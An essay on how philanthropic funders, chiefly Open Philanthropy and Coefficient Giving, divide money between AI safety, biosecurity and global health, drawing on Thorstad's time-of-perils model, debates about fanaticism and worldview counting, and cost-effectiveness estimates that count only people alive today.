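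Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget is now more than thirty times the earlier figure. On the rough curve Karnofsky guessed in 2016, that increase would leave the last dollar doing about a twelfth as much good as before. If the future holds 10¹⁴ people, that dollar would still do over 300 times as much good as a dollar spent on nets. Coefficient Giving has argued that AI safety remains underfunded for the size of the risk, and noted that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023. Falling returns are a bigger problem for the case for funding AI safety over work on other existential risks, because a twelvefold drop could easily make pandemic preparedness the better use of the next dollar. Donors could also invest the money and spend it when they know more, which Greaves and MacAskill regard as a serious option.

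Critics who want Open Philanthropy to compare causes on a single scale do not always say how much funding AI risk should get. Sempere gave no percentage and admitted that he had little insight into Open Philanthropy's inner workings. Greaves and MacAskill do not say what share any foundation should give to AI risk.

Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher whose job was to help decide how much money each worldview should get, gave a clearer answer in a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She said that most reasonable ways of comparing the stakes on a common scale would give all the money to the long-termist worldview. That does not mean all of it would go to AI. She thought AI was probably a bigger problem than biosecurity, but that the last dollar spent on AI would probably do less good than the last dollar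 spent on biosecurity.

### If the danger never passes

People who want more funding for work on AI risk often argue that humanity is in great danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows that a high level of danger can make reducing that danger less valuable.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Let *W* be the expected value of the future. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* and faces the same prospects again. So:

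- *W* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *W*), which means that surviving this century is worth *v* + *W* = *v*/*r*.
- Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, which is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The *r* cancels out because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to protect. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Even removing all of it is worth only one century. If donors count percentage points instead of fractions, their work is less valuable when risk is high. A cut of one point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%, and half a century when it is 2%.

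Assuming that the future gets better over time raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If the centuries are worth *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half the value of the present century. If value instead grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century. With that faster growth and a risk of only 0.2% per century, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 times the present century, so the value is astronomical only for people who think the risk is low. Thorstad also considers reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century, which at a risk of 20% is still worth only five-ninths of a century.

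The model shows that Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate assumes a low risk per century. If risk is constant, humanity can expect to last 10,000 centuries only if the risk is about 0.01% per century. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should expect about four more centuries.

AI safety can still do more good than nets under Thorstad's result. Suppose that a century contains ten billion lives. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion of nets saves 250,000 people, or 1/40,000 of those lives. AI spending therefore does more good if $1 billion removes more than 1/40,000 of this century's total existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill use a 0.1% risk from AI, and their $1 billion removes 1% of it. If the total risk from all sources is 20%, that is 1/20,000 of the total, which makes AI spending twice as good as nets. If AI accounts for half of the 20%, removing 1% of the AI risk is 200 times as good as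 nets.

Under constant risk, the case for prioritising AI risk therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from AI and how much of that danger money can remove. With a twofold advantage, diminishing returns favour splitting the budget, but a 200-fold advantage would still justify giving AI risk most of it on Karnofsky's curve.

### Why the danger might pass

The astronomical values return if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries are much safer. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose that the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, *s*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

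*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The first term is never worth more than one century. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, which is very large if *s* is very small. The next table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
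|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument works only if the danger ends soon and the risk falls a long way. Thorstad compares the situation to having a 20% chance of dying each day. Someone who faces those odds for a weekend should do a great deal to survive, but someone who faces them for a year will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

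Cotra also thought the fall in risk mattered, telling 80,000 Hours that without a later, safer period, the effect of reducing risk today would be "much more washed out". She was not convinced that a long future on Earth, with risks like today's, would make existential risk the top priority. When she investigated whether humanity could reach safety by spreading through space, she found the case for sending biological humans hard to defend. The most conservative route she found involved uploading people into computers and sending the uploads instead.

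Thorstad examines several reasons to expect the risk to fall and finds none convincing. Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wise enough to handle its inventions, and the philosopher Toby Ord hopes that it will acquire collective virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that unity would not reduce the risk enough. A country with 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it acted on behalf of everyone, and the hypothesis requires a far larger change.

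Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a more definite mechanism. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that uses its resources optimally moves workers and research into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis. But in the model the danger comes from consumption, while people who think existential risk is high mostly fear new technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, although each country would rather let others pay for safety.

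Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a small part of existential risk. Ord estimates natural risk at one in 10,000 over the next century and total risk at one in six. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth.

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post presenting the same argument, thought Thorstad underestimated what engineering can do. The commenter argued that engineers routinely reduce failure rates by enormous factors, and that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to break than an aeroplane. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers learned to make aeroplanes safe by studying crashes, and nobody would be left to study an extinction.

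The most important possibility for AI funding is that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote and sets it aside. In Greaves and MacAskill's similar scenarios, whoever controls the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, might keep control for as long as civilisation lasts. If so, most of the danger lies in a single transition, and Thorstad's model, which assumes the same risk every century, is a poor guide to the value of AI safety. The model is a better guide if advanced AI is a permanent hazard, as nuclear weapons have been since 1945.

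Reducing this century's risk can have a high expected value even if a donor doubts that the danger will pass. Suppose the donor thinks there is only a 10% chance that it will, but that if it does, the dangerous period will last two centuries and the risk afterward will be one in a million per century. Cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth would then be worth about 16,000 centuries if the danger passes, and so about 1,600 in expectation. Thorstad's doubts about the supporting arguments are reasonable, but a donor who accepts expected value would have to be almost certain that the risk will stay high for the value to fall back to *fv*.

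### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some philosophers would reject that last calculation as fanatical, because almost all of the expected value comes from an unlikely possibility. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly fail, and the 1,000 people will die. Greaves and MacAskill consider this objection one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

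Avoiding fanaticism creates problems too. Greaves and MacAskill cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a series of gambles that starts with a large, certain benefit. Each later gamble has a slightly lower chance of success and a much bigger prize. Taking each step looks sensible, but the series ends with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. To avoid that, a person must refuse at least one step, and so hold that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight drop in the chance of success. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They show that timidity also makes a gamble's value depend on parts of the world that the gamble cannot affect.

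Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the probabilities are so small that acting on them is fanatical. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, a trip with about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers this fanatical. They estimate that spending $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. They accept that this reply is weaker for an individual who gives $10,000, but it applies to Coefficient Giving, which is on course to spend $1 billion on AI safety in a single year.

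The reply covers the chance that the money works, but the argument also uses small probabilities to estimate the size of the future. A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system is enough to produce the 10¹⁸ figure. A donor who ignored all chances below one in a million would have to drop that possibility, but could still base the case for AI spending on a million years of life on Earth. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety would then still be 4,000 times as good as nets. Rejecting fanaticism therefore removes the largest numbers without necessarily changing the ranking. The time-of-perils hypothesis matters more, because humanity is very unlikely to last a million years unless the risk is low or soon will be.

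Philosophers also disagree about how risk aversion affects the argument. Greaves and MacAskill think it strengthens their case, since the money would help prevent catastrophes. Richard Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that even someone who accepts long-termist values should use a decision theory that can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. He argues that such theories do not recommend long-termist projects and sometimes recommend hastening extinction. Hastening extinction makes sense under these theories if the worst outcome is a long future full of suffering, which extinction would prevent. The objection is strongest against work that only keeps humanity alive. Work to prevent a permanent AI dictatorship could remain attractive, because it aims to avert one of those terrible futures.

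### Why Open Philanthropy did not go all in

Cotra thought diminishing returns explained why Open Philanthropy's long-termist staff funded both AI and biosecurity, but not why the organization also funded global health. She told 80,000 Hours that, within the long-termist worldview, the future might be 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. Even a remote chance of helping it would then be better than any gift to people alive now, and so would saving the money until such a chance appeared.

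Cotra compared following the philosophy to its conclusions to a "train going to crazy town". In her analogy, near-termist staff get off before the stop where existential risk is all that matters, while long-termist staff stay on. She had been more in favour of going all in until she considered where the train went next.

One later stop is the doomsday argument. Suppose you wake in a numbered box, knowing only that a coin toss decided whether there would be ten boxes or ten billion. If your box is number three, ten boxes seems far more likely. By similar reasoning, people who find themselves early in human history should suspect that it will be short and that they can do little to lengthen it. Another stop is the simulation argument, which holds that a vast future civilisation might run many simulations of periods like ours, so we may be living in one. Cotra also noted that if the worldviews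 had made a bargain before anyone knew the size of the universe, long-termists would have given up nearly all their influence in smaller universes in return for more in the largest.

She reached no firm conclusion about these puzzles, but they led her to stranger ideas than she was comfortable with and made her more sympathetic to people who had stopped one step earlier in the argument. This is a reason for humility about long chains of philosophical argument, but it doesn't show that the astronomical-value argument contains a mistake or explain why that step is the right place to stop. A committed long-termist could reply that discomfort is a poor reason to forgo so much expected good.

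Cotra's practical reasons are easier to assess. Open Philanthropy was trying to show that careful, large-scale philanthropy aimed at helping others as much as possible could work. If it put everything into long-termist causes, it might not see results within its staff's lifetimes, would struggle to show that its grants had caused any results it did see, and would have few chances to correct mistakes. Failure in those causes could discredit this whole approach to philanthropy. Like Karnofsky's practical arguments, these are good reasons to keep some money in other causes, but not necessarily much.

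Cotra knew of nobody at Open Philanthropy who openly argued for giving everything to long-termism. She thought the staff most and least favourable to it might differ by no more than a factor of two in the share they would give it. If so, and if the most favourable would have given it everything, the least favourable would have given it at least half.

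## How worldviews are counted, and why AI shares a budget with biosecurity

Changing the list of worldviews can alter long-termism's share of the money as much as the staff disagreements Cotra described can, even if nobody changes their mind about AI, animals or the future.

### How four worldviews became three

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy built its list by crossing two questions: whether animals such as chickens have moral weight, and whether to judge grants by their effect on the long-run future. The answers combine into four worldviews:

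- animal-inclusive and long-termist
- human-centric and long-termist
- animal-inclusive and near-termist
- human-centric and near-termist

Open Philanthropy then treated the two long-termist worldviews as one, because it thought it could judge grants under both by their effect on the odds that civilisation one day becomes "highly enlightened, empowered, and robust". It kept the near-termist worldviews separate because hen welfare campaigns look excellent under one and worthless under the other.

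An equal split would give long-termism 50% of the money before the merger and 33% after it. Open Philanthropy did not plan an equal split, and weighting by credence removes this problem, since a funder with 25% credence in each of the four worldviews has 50% in the merged one. But staff have to supply the credences, and they may give long-termism a different total when asked to weigh three worldviews than when asked to weigh four. Open Philanthropy also kept citing both long-termist worldviews as support. It expected long-termist causes to get at least half the money partly because they looked strong whether or not animals count.

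The post acknowledged that the two questions were crude. People can agree about cows but disagree about chickens. One near-termist might count only good that someone could observe within about 50 years, while another might count future generations up to a cap of 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. Open Philanthropy also considered making the dispute between sequence and cluster thinking a third question. Three yes-or-no questions would have produced eight worldviews before any merging.

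Some of the planned buckets did not come from a worldview. Scientific research and policy work were each to get at least $50 million a year, largely because experience and contacts in those fields would be useful whichever worldview proved right. Under the bucket for straightforward charity, staff would recommend making up the difference if the other buckets sent less than 10% of the money to such charities. Karnofsky, who wrote the post, admitted that he had no highly satisfying account of why this mattered. Other board members shared his intuition that it did, and some worried that without such giving an ambitious foundation might deceive itself about how much good it was doing.

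Coefficient Giving's current list again has four worldviews, but they are different ones. Scientific and technological progress, a practical bucket in 2018, is now a worldview. Global catastrophic risk has replaced long-termism, and the animal-inclusive worldview is no longer divided into near-termist and long-termist versions. The worldviews differ in their morals, the evidence they rely on and their theories of how change happens, so the list could not be derived by combining answers to yes-or-no questions. An equal split would now give the worldview that contains AI 25%, half of what long-termism would have received before the 2018 merger.

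### The same problem in moral philosophy

Philosophers use the term "problem of individuation" for the question of whether two moral views are versions of one theory or separate theories. Some rules for acting under moral uncertainty give different answers depending on how that question is settled. The best-known example is My Favourite Theory, the rule that people who are unsure about morality should follow the theory they find most credible.

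*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) discusses a counterexample from MacAskill. Suppose someone has 90% credence in prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and 10% in utilitarianism, which gives equal benefits equal weight. She doesn't know how much more benefits to the worse off matter, so she splits her 90% evenly among ten versions of prioritarianism. Each version gets only 9%, which makes utilitarianism her favourite theory. My Favourite Theory then implies that she should follow utilitarianism, even when all ten versions of prioritarianism imply that doing so is wrong. If she counted prioritarianism as a single theory, it would be her favourite, with 90% credence.

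In 2014, Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two views are versions of the same theory only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. This principle is precise, but it separates the ten versions of prioritarianism, which produces the odd verdict. Gustafsson is willing to accept that verdict. He argues that critics who insist the versions belong together must think there is a better, non-arbitrary way to group theories, which My Favourite Theory could then adopt. He adds that a theory with an arbitrary element, such as an exact extra weight for the worst off, may deserve to be at a disadvantage. His reply defends My Favourite Theory against the objection, but it is little help to a foundation, which needs the grouping principle before it can divide any money.

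Christian Tarsney's remedy, as Gustafsson describes it, is to form broader groups by combining theories wherever their content allows a comparison of value, and then to follow the most credible group. The versions of prioritarianism would probably end up in the same group.

The way worldviews are counted doesn't matter to anyone who maximises expected choiceworthiness, which *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends for theories whose values can be compared. This approach averages the theories' values, weighted by credence, so splitting a theory with 50% credence into two identical theories with 25% each leaves the result unchanged. But the average requires a common unit. A funder that rejects one, as Coefficient Giving does, has to decide how to count worldviews and needs a reason for its choice.

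Rules that divide money in proportion to credence depend less on how worldviews are counted than My Favourite Theory does. Under these rules, splitting a worldview in two matters only if the halves would spend the money differently. Suppose a funder has 50% credence in long-termism, made up of 30% for a version that prioritises AI and 20% for a version that prioritises pandemics. If long-termism counts as one worldview, the funder can spend that whole half of the budget on AI. If the versions count separately, pandemic work is guaranteed 20% of the budget, unless bargaining between the two versions leads to a different split.

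Gustafsson and Torpman's principle would also have blocked the 2018 merger. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, notes that reducing catastrophic risk could do harm if the future holds more suffering than happiness, for example if factory farming continues indefinitely. An animal-inclusive long-termist who expected such a future might oppose the work to prevent extinction that a human-centric long-termist would put first. Open Philanthropy's measure avoids this conflict by counting only progress towards an enlightened civilisation, and its post claimed only that the two worldviews were almost the same in practice. That is a sensible basis for a working budget, but it assumes an optimistic future for animals.

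### Chappell's alternative list

Much of the detailed criticism of the buckets comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. In *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2024) supports worldview diversification but thinks Open Philanthropy's list of worldviews cannot justify the organization's own grants.

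His target is the human-centric near-termist worldview, which protects global health from competition with both AI and animal welfare. As he understands it, people arrive there by answering two moral questions, whether to favour our own species and whether to care only about those alive now, and he does not find either question especially uncertain. A near-termist who stops favouring humans may have to put vast numbers of shrimp ahead of poor people. Chappell thinks the best case for global health is that healthy people reliably make the world better able to deal with whatever comes later. He would replace the old list with three buckets:

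- Pure suffering reduction, which is mainly work on animal welfare.
- Reliable global capacity growth, which covers most of global health and development.
- High-impact long shots, which include work on AI and other existential risks.

The choice between them depends on how much one trusts explicit estimates of expected value, and on how one weighs improving human lives, including all the good those people go on to do, against relieving suffering. People who trust the estimates will favour long shots, while those who don't will favour capacity growth unless they also doubt that the people helped will go on to do much good.

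The new boundaries would move some causes. End-of-life care relieves suffering without adding much capacity, so it would compete with animal welfare for funding. If anyone found a reliable way to raise birth rates, it might compete with bed nets.

Chappell called the scheme conservative in practice, and several commenters disagreed. One argued that a funder trying to build capacity would choose beneficiaries by how much they were likely to contribute later, which could mean abandoning people in extreme poverty. Chappell answered that saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that this probably outweighs any difference in later contribution. Another commenter thought that AI governance, better institutional decision-making and the protection of liberal democracy would build capacity better than GiveWell's charities do. If that is right, some AI grants would compete with global health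 for money from the bucket that Chappell designed to protect it. A third worried that automation might eventually leave human labour with little or no productive value, so that saving lives today would add little to the world's long-run capacity.

Other commenters objected that most people who fund bed nets think saving a child's life is good in itself, and that Chappell has no bucket for this. He replied that he saw no principled way to value saving a life beyond the welfare it brings to the person saved. One critic thought it would be dishonest for Open Philanthropy to adopt a rationale that was not its real reason for funding global health, and Chappell said he was trying to change that reason.

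Chappell says his two questions are largely empirical, which leads to the objection that matters most to a funder. A commenter asked why the funder should not give each answer a probability and calculate expected value across them, as it would with other doubts about what a grant achieves. Open Philanthropy had said much the same about whether chickens are conscious. The commenter expected some existential-risk work to have the highest expected value, unless the funder gave weight to certain moral views, such as person-affecting ones, or to a dislike of gambles that will probably make no difference. On this account, a funder would do better to divide worldviews by moral view and attitude to risk. Chappell's scheme gives a clearer reason for funding global health than the 2018 list did, but a weaker reason for protecting it with a bucket.

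### From long-termism to catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy treated global catastrophic risk as a category before it had a long-termist bucket. In an early post on GiveWell's blog, it named global catastrophic risk and US policy as the two types of cause that its staff now felt familiar with. By 2018, long-termism was the main reason for funding work on these risks and the standard for judging it, although Karnofsky noted that benefits to people already alive could be enough to justify some of it.

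In 2021 Alexander Berger became co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy alongside Karnofsky, and the organization divided its grantmaking between them. Karnofsky kept AI and biosecurity, and his team still judged grants by the long-termist standard, often with thin evidence. Berger's side took the name Global Health and Wellbeing because "near-termism" had wrongly suggested that it did not value future generations.

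About two years later, in 2023, Open Philanthropy renamed its long-termist portfolio Global Catastrophic Risks. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the reason was that AI and biological risks are not only long-term issues. The team that draws people into the field changed its name from Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) to Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

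Claire Zabel, who led that team, had explained the thinking more fully in a July 2022 memo, though she presented it as her own view and not the foundation's. In the version published a year later as *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) argues that people who believe a new technology might soon kill them and their families do not need a theory about distant generations to want to stop it. The theory had mattered more when the dangers seemed remote. Since then AI had advanced quickly, and COVID-19, which many respected institutions handled worse than people expected, had made man-made pandemics easier to take seriously. She feared that the philosophical framing was putting off capable people.

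Barnes saw the shift in several organisations at once and suspected that worries about public relations explained almost all of it. Zabel replied that this was not her main motive, and that shorter AI timelines had since persuaded her further. The date of her memo supports her, because she wrote it several months before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022 and its founder, a prominent effective altruist and a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, became an embarrassment to the movement.

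The new name also changes what counts as success. Barnes points out that long-termists see an enormous difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody, provided the survivors would recover. Someone who simply wants fewer catastrophes sees much less difference. This could change how AI and pandemics rank. One person who replied to Barnes found it easy to imagine a virus that kills half the world, but not one that reaches every bunker and remote village, so pandemic work looks better when the aim is to prevent mass death than when it is to prevent extinction. Another replied that a few thousand survivors would be vulnerable for a long time, and that such a pandemic might still destroy humanity's long-term potential.

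Barnes raised a harder problem for the buckets themselves. If work on catastrophic risks is the best way to help people alive today, a donor choosing between it and global health is no longer choosing between worldviews and can compare their cost-effectiveness. Berger's explanation of the name gives a reason to make that comparison. Coefficient Giving can answer that its catastrophic-risk worldview still covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which has no obvious equivalent in bed nets. But when it defends a grant by the lives that might be saved in the next few decades, the grant can be measured in the same unit as a malaria grant, so incommensurability is no reason to keep the two in separate buckets.

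The AI programme has since moved further from biosecurity in name. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed it from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI (*AI Program Update*, 2025). The vast majority of its grants still aimed at preventing catastrophe, but the new name covers anything that helps humanity through the transition to transformative AI. In November the organisation turned its focus areas into funds, so a donor can now support AI work alone. The forum post *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today* describes how the capacity-building programme's work was divided between the AI fund and a fund for catastrophic risks in general.

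### One budget for AI and pandemics

AI and biosecurity still belong to one worldview for donors who ask how to divide their money, and one person leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on both. The best argument for grouping them is that people who disagree about the two causes mostly disagree about facts. They want to prevent the same kind of disaster, but differ over whether an AI system or an engineered virus is more likely to cause it, and over what money can do about either. By Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2018, expected value is the right tool for such disagreements.

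There are also practical arguments for a shared budget. Grantmakers in both fields have to judge projects by intermediate signs of progress, and some of the same recruitment, training and career advice serves both. A shared budget also lets a funder move money between the fields when one runs short of good proposals, which is useful if the funder expects, as Cotra did, that the last dollar will do more good in biosecurity.

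However, researchers can study past outbreaks and test vaccines, while nobody has yet observed an AI takeover. Pandemic work can also be useful even if no catastrophe occurs. In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for information about using far-ultraviolet light to stop germs spreading, which might also reduce ordinary infections.

In a footnote, Chappell suggested splitting speculative causes into moderate and extreme ones, and described pandemic preparedness as "far more robust, but lower EV [expected value], than AI risk work". One of his commenters suggested dividing every cause into grounded and speculative parts. Within catastrophic risk, pandemic prevention would go in the grounded part and attacks by extremely powerful AI in the speculative part.

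If funders divide a shared budget by expected value alone, pandemic work gets no extra money for being more robust, beyond what the estimates already include. On Karnofsky's rough curve, if AI work did ten times as much good as pandemic work for the same sum, pandemic work would ideally get less than 4% of the budget. With the 5,000-fold gap in Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, it would get about $5 in every $1 million.

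Coefficient Giving actually split its money very differently, committing about five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in 2025. On the same curve, that ratio would be right if a given sum did a little over three times as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity. Its staff may think the gap is that small, they may be giving credit for robustness, or biosecurity may be getting as much as its grantmakers can spend well.

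The AI and pandemic budgets have both grown at least fivefold since 2024, so AI has not visibly crowded out pandemic work so far. AI may even have helped biosecurity. Berger describes an internal review, begun at the end of 2022, that divided money between only two areas, global health and wellbeing and global catastrophic risks. Staff decided to aim to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks, including biosecurity, over the next few years, partly because of rapid progress in AI. But sharing a budget with AI also leaves biosecurity exposed if the donors lose confidence in AI work. Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is the main limit on its growth in these fields, so AI could crowd out biosecurity by taking up its leaders' attention.

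In 2018, Open Philanthropy mentioned a separate pandemic bucket as one possibility. Adding one to today's list would make five worldviews, and an equal split would then give AI and pandemics a combined 40% instead of 25%. If the split were by credence, their combined share would stay the same, but part of it would be reserved for pandemics.

Whether pandemic work deserves that guarantee depends on what makes two worldviews different. If they must differ morally, AI and pandemics belong in the same bucket, and scientific progress might have to join global health. If a different standard of evidence is enough, pandemic preparedness has a good claim to its own bucket. Coefficient Giving uses both criteria to describe its worldviews and does not say which takes priority.

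## Cost-effectiveness estimates that count only people alive today

A funder can compare an AI grant with a malaria grant by estimating how many years of healthy life each saves for people alive today. This comparison matters more the sooner transformative AI is expected. The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that many experts now think it may arrive within a few years. If it does, near-termists also have reason to fund work on its dangers, and there is much less reason to keep near-termist and longtermist budgets separate.

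Karnofsky has accepted much of this argument. In the blog essay *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, he wrote that he cared about AI risk mostly because it was very large and very neglected. He thought it would deserve attention even if estimates of how many people it might affect were much lower.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy thought that near-termist, human-centric standards alone might justify some work on global catastrophic risks. This was one reason for a separate straightforward-charity bucket, since allocating the near-termist bucket strictly by those standards might leave almost nothing for charities like those GiveWell recommends. The original framework therefore relied on the straightforward-charity bucket, rather than on near-termism, to keep funding for malaria nets from going to AI risk.

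### What $1 billion has to achieve

Coefficient Giving's global health bar is one year of healthy life for every $100. Suppose that the 8 billion people alive today have 40 healthy years left on average. Extinction today would take 320 billion healthy years from them, so at that bar preventing certain extinction is worth $32 trillion. Spending $1 billion on AI safety therefore meets the bar if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 32,000, or about 0.003 percentage points. That is roughly the reduction Coefficient Giving's whole AI safety budget for 2026 would need to achieve. However, a funding bar applies to the last dollar spent, and because returns diminish, the last grant is harder to justify than the budget as a whole.

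The threshold depends on the bar and on when the catastrophe would happen. Before July 2026, the bar was twice as strict, at one healthy year for every $50. If the catastrophe is decades away, some of the people alive today will have died of other causes by then, and the rest will have fewer years to lose. The table assumes that people's remaining lifetimes are spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, and it does not discount later benefits.

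| When extinction would happen | Years lost per person now alive | Cut in risk that $1 billion must buy, at $100 a year | At $50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 0.003 points | 0.006 points |
| In 10 years | 31 | 0.004 points | 0.008 points |
| In 20 years | 22.5 | 0.006 points | 0.011 points |
| In 40 years | 10 | 0.0125 points | 0.025 points |

If people have an average of 30 healthy years left instead of 40, the first figure rises from 0.003 to 0.004. Near-termists who also count future generations, up to Open Philanthropy's suggested cap, would require a cut at most a tenth as large.

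How hard it is to lower the risk of extinction from AI by 0.003 percentage points depends on how large the risk is. To meet the global health bar, $1 billion would have to remove one part in 3,200 of the risk if it is 10%, but one part in 32 if it is 0.1%. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, about a third of what the bar requires when only people alive today are counted.

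The calculation also counts only deaths, so it gives little credit for preventing a permanent AI dictatorship that leaves most people alive and healthy.

### Estimates made for governments

Economists usually ask how much people would pay for their own safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies will spend to prevent one death. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares the problem to Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP.

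Jones's baseline case has a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Half of that risk is unavoidable, and spending a year's GDP would halve the rest. Giving no weight to future generations, he calculates that a country should spend 15.8% of its GDP every year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Over 10 million runs with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs, the best choice is to spend nothing, because the risk is low or money does little to reduce it.

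The baseline result in the March 2025 version of the paper conflicts with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 to someone who would pay $100,000 to remove all of it. The conflict appears to come from a units error, because the equations measure spending in ten-year blocks of income and the value of life in single years of income. With consistent units, the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best choice in the baseline case is to spend nothing.

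Jones kept his main conclusion, that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, when he published the paper as a book chapter. The general argument can still work for people who think the danger is greater. With the corrected arithmetic, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk reaches about 2.5%, if money is as effective as he assumes.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply a similar method to AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the risk from the three sources at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. They propose measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years, and they judge that these would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

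The benefit follows in a few steps:

- With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of dying falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them is $517 billion.

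The measures therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if future generations are not counted. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. They also think governments should avoid the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices.

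However, we can learn little about AI from the estimate. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Nearly all the rest is for pandemic defences, and they do not say how much of the 0.1 points each part would provide.

A government's test is also far easier to pass than a foundation's. Shulman and Thornley value each life saved at $7 million or more, while Coefficient Giving's global health bar comes to $4,000 for saving a person with 40 years left to live. If spending $400 billion lowers the chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If it lowers the chance by 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000. The measures are therefore excellent value for the US government, but on average they cost 4 to 20 times as much per life as the global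 health bar allows. A foundation might do better by paying for research and advocacy that persuade the government to fund the measures.

### Estimates made for donors

Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, compared causes by the cost of saving one person alive today. His rough estimates were $375 for work on AI risk, $1,000 for pandemics, $1,250 for nuclear war and $4,500 for GiveWell's charities. He estimated that animal welfare work could do the equivalent for $450.

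The AI figure comes from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1%. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending and a total risk of 10%, so $3 billion would save 8 million lives in expectation. AI work looks 12 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities on these numbers, but Lifland thought estimates this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. He concluded that anyone who puts existential risk well ahead of everything else probably has to care about future people. Counting lives rather than years of life also favours AI slightly, because nets mostly save young children, who have perhaps 60 years ahead of them, whereas the average victim of extinction would lose 40.

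Lifland was partly answering a writer who thought $30 million could probably reduce the risk of apocalypse by much more than one in a million. Lifland did not find this obvious. A one-in-a-million reduction for $30 million is almost exactly what is needed to meet the $100 bar.

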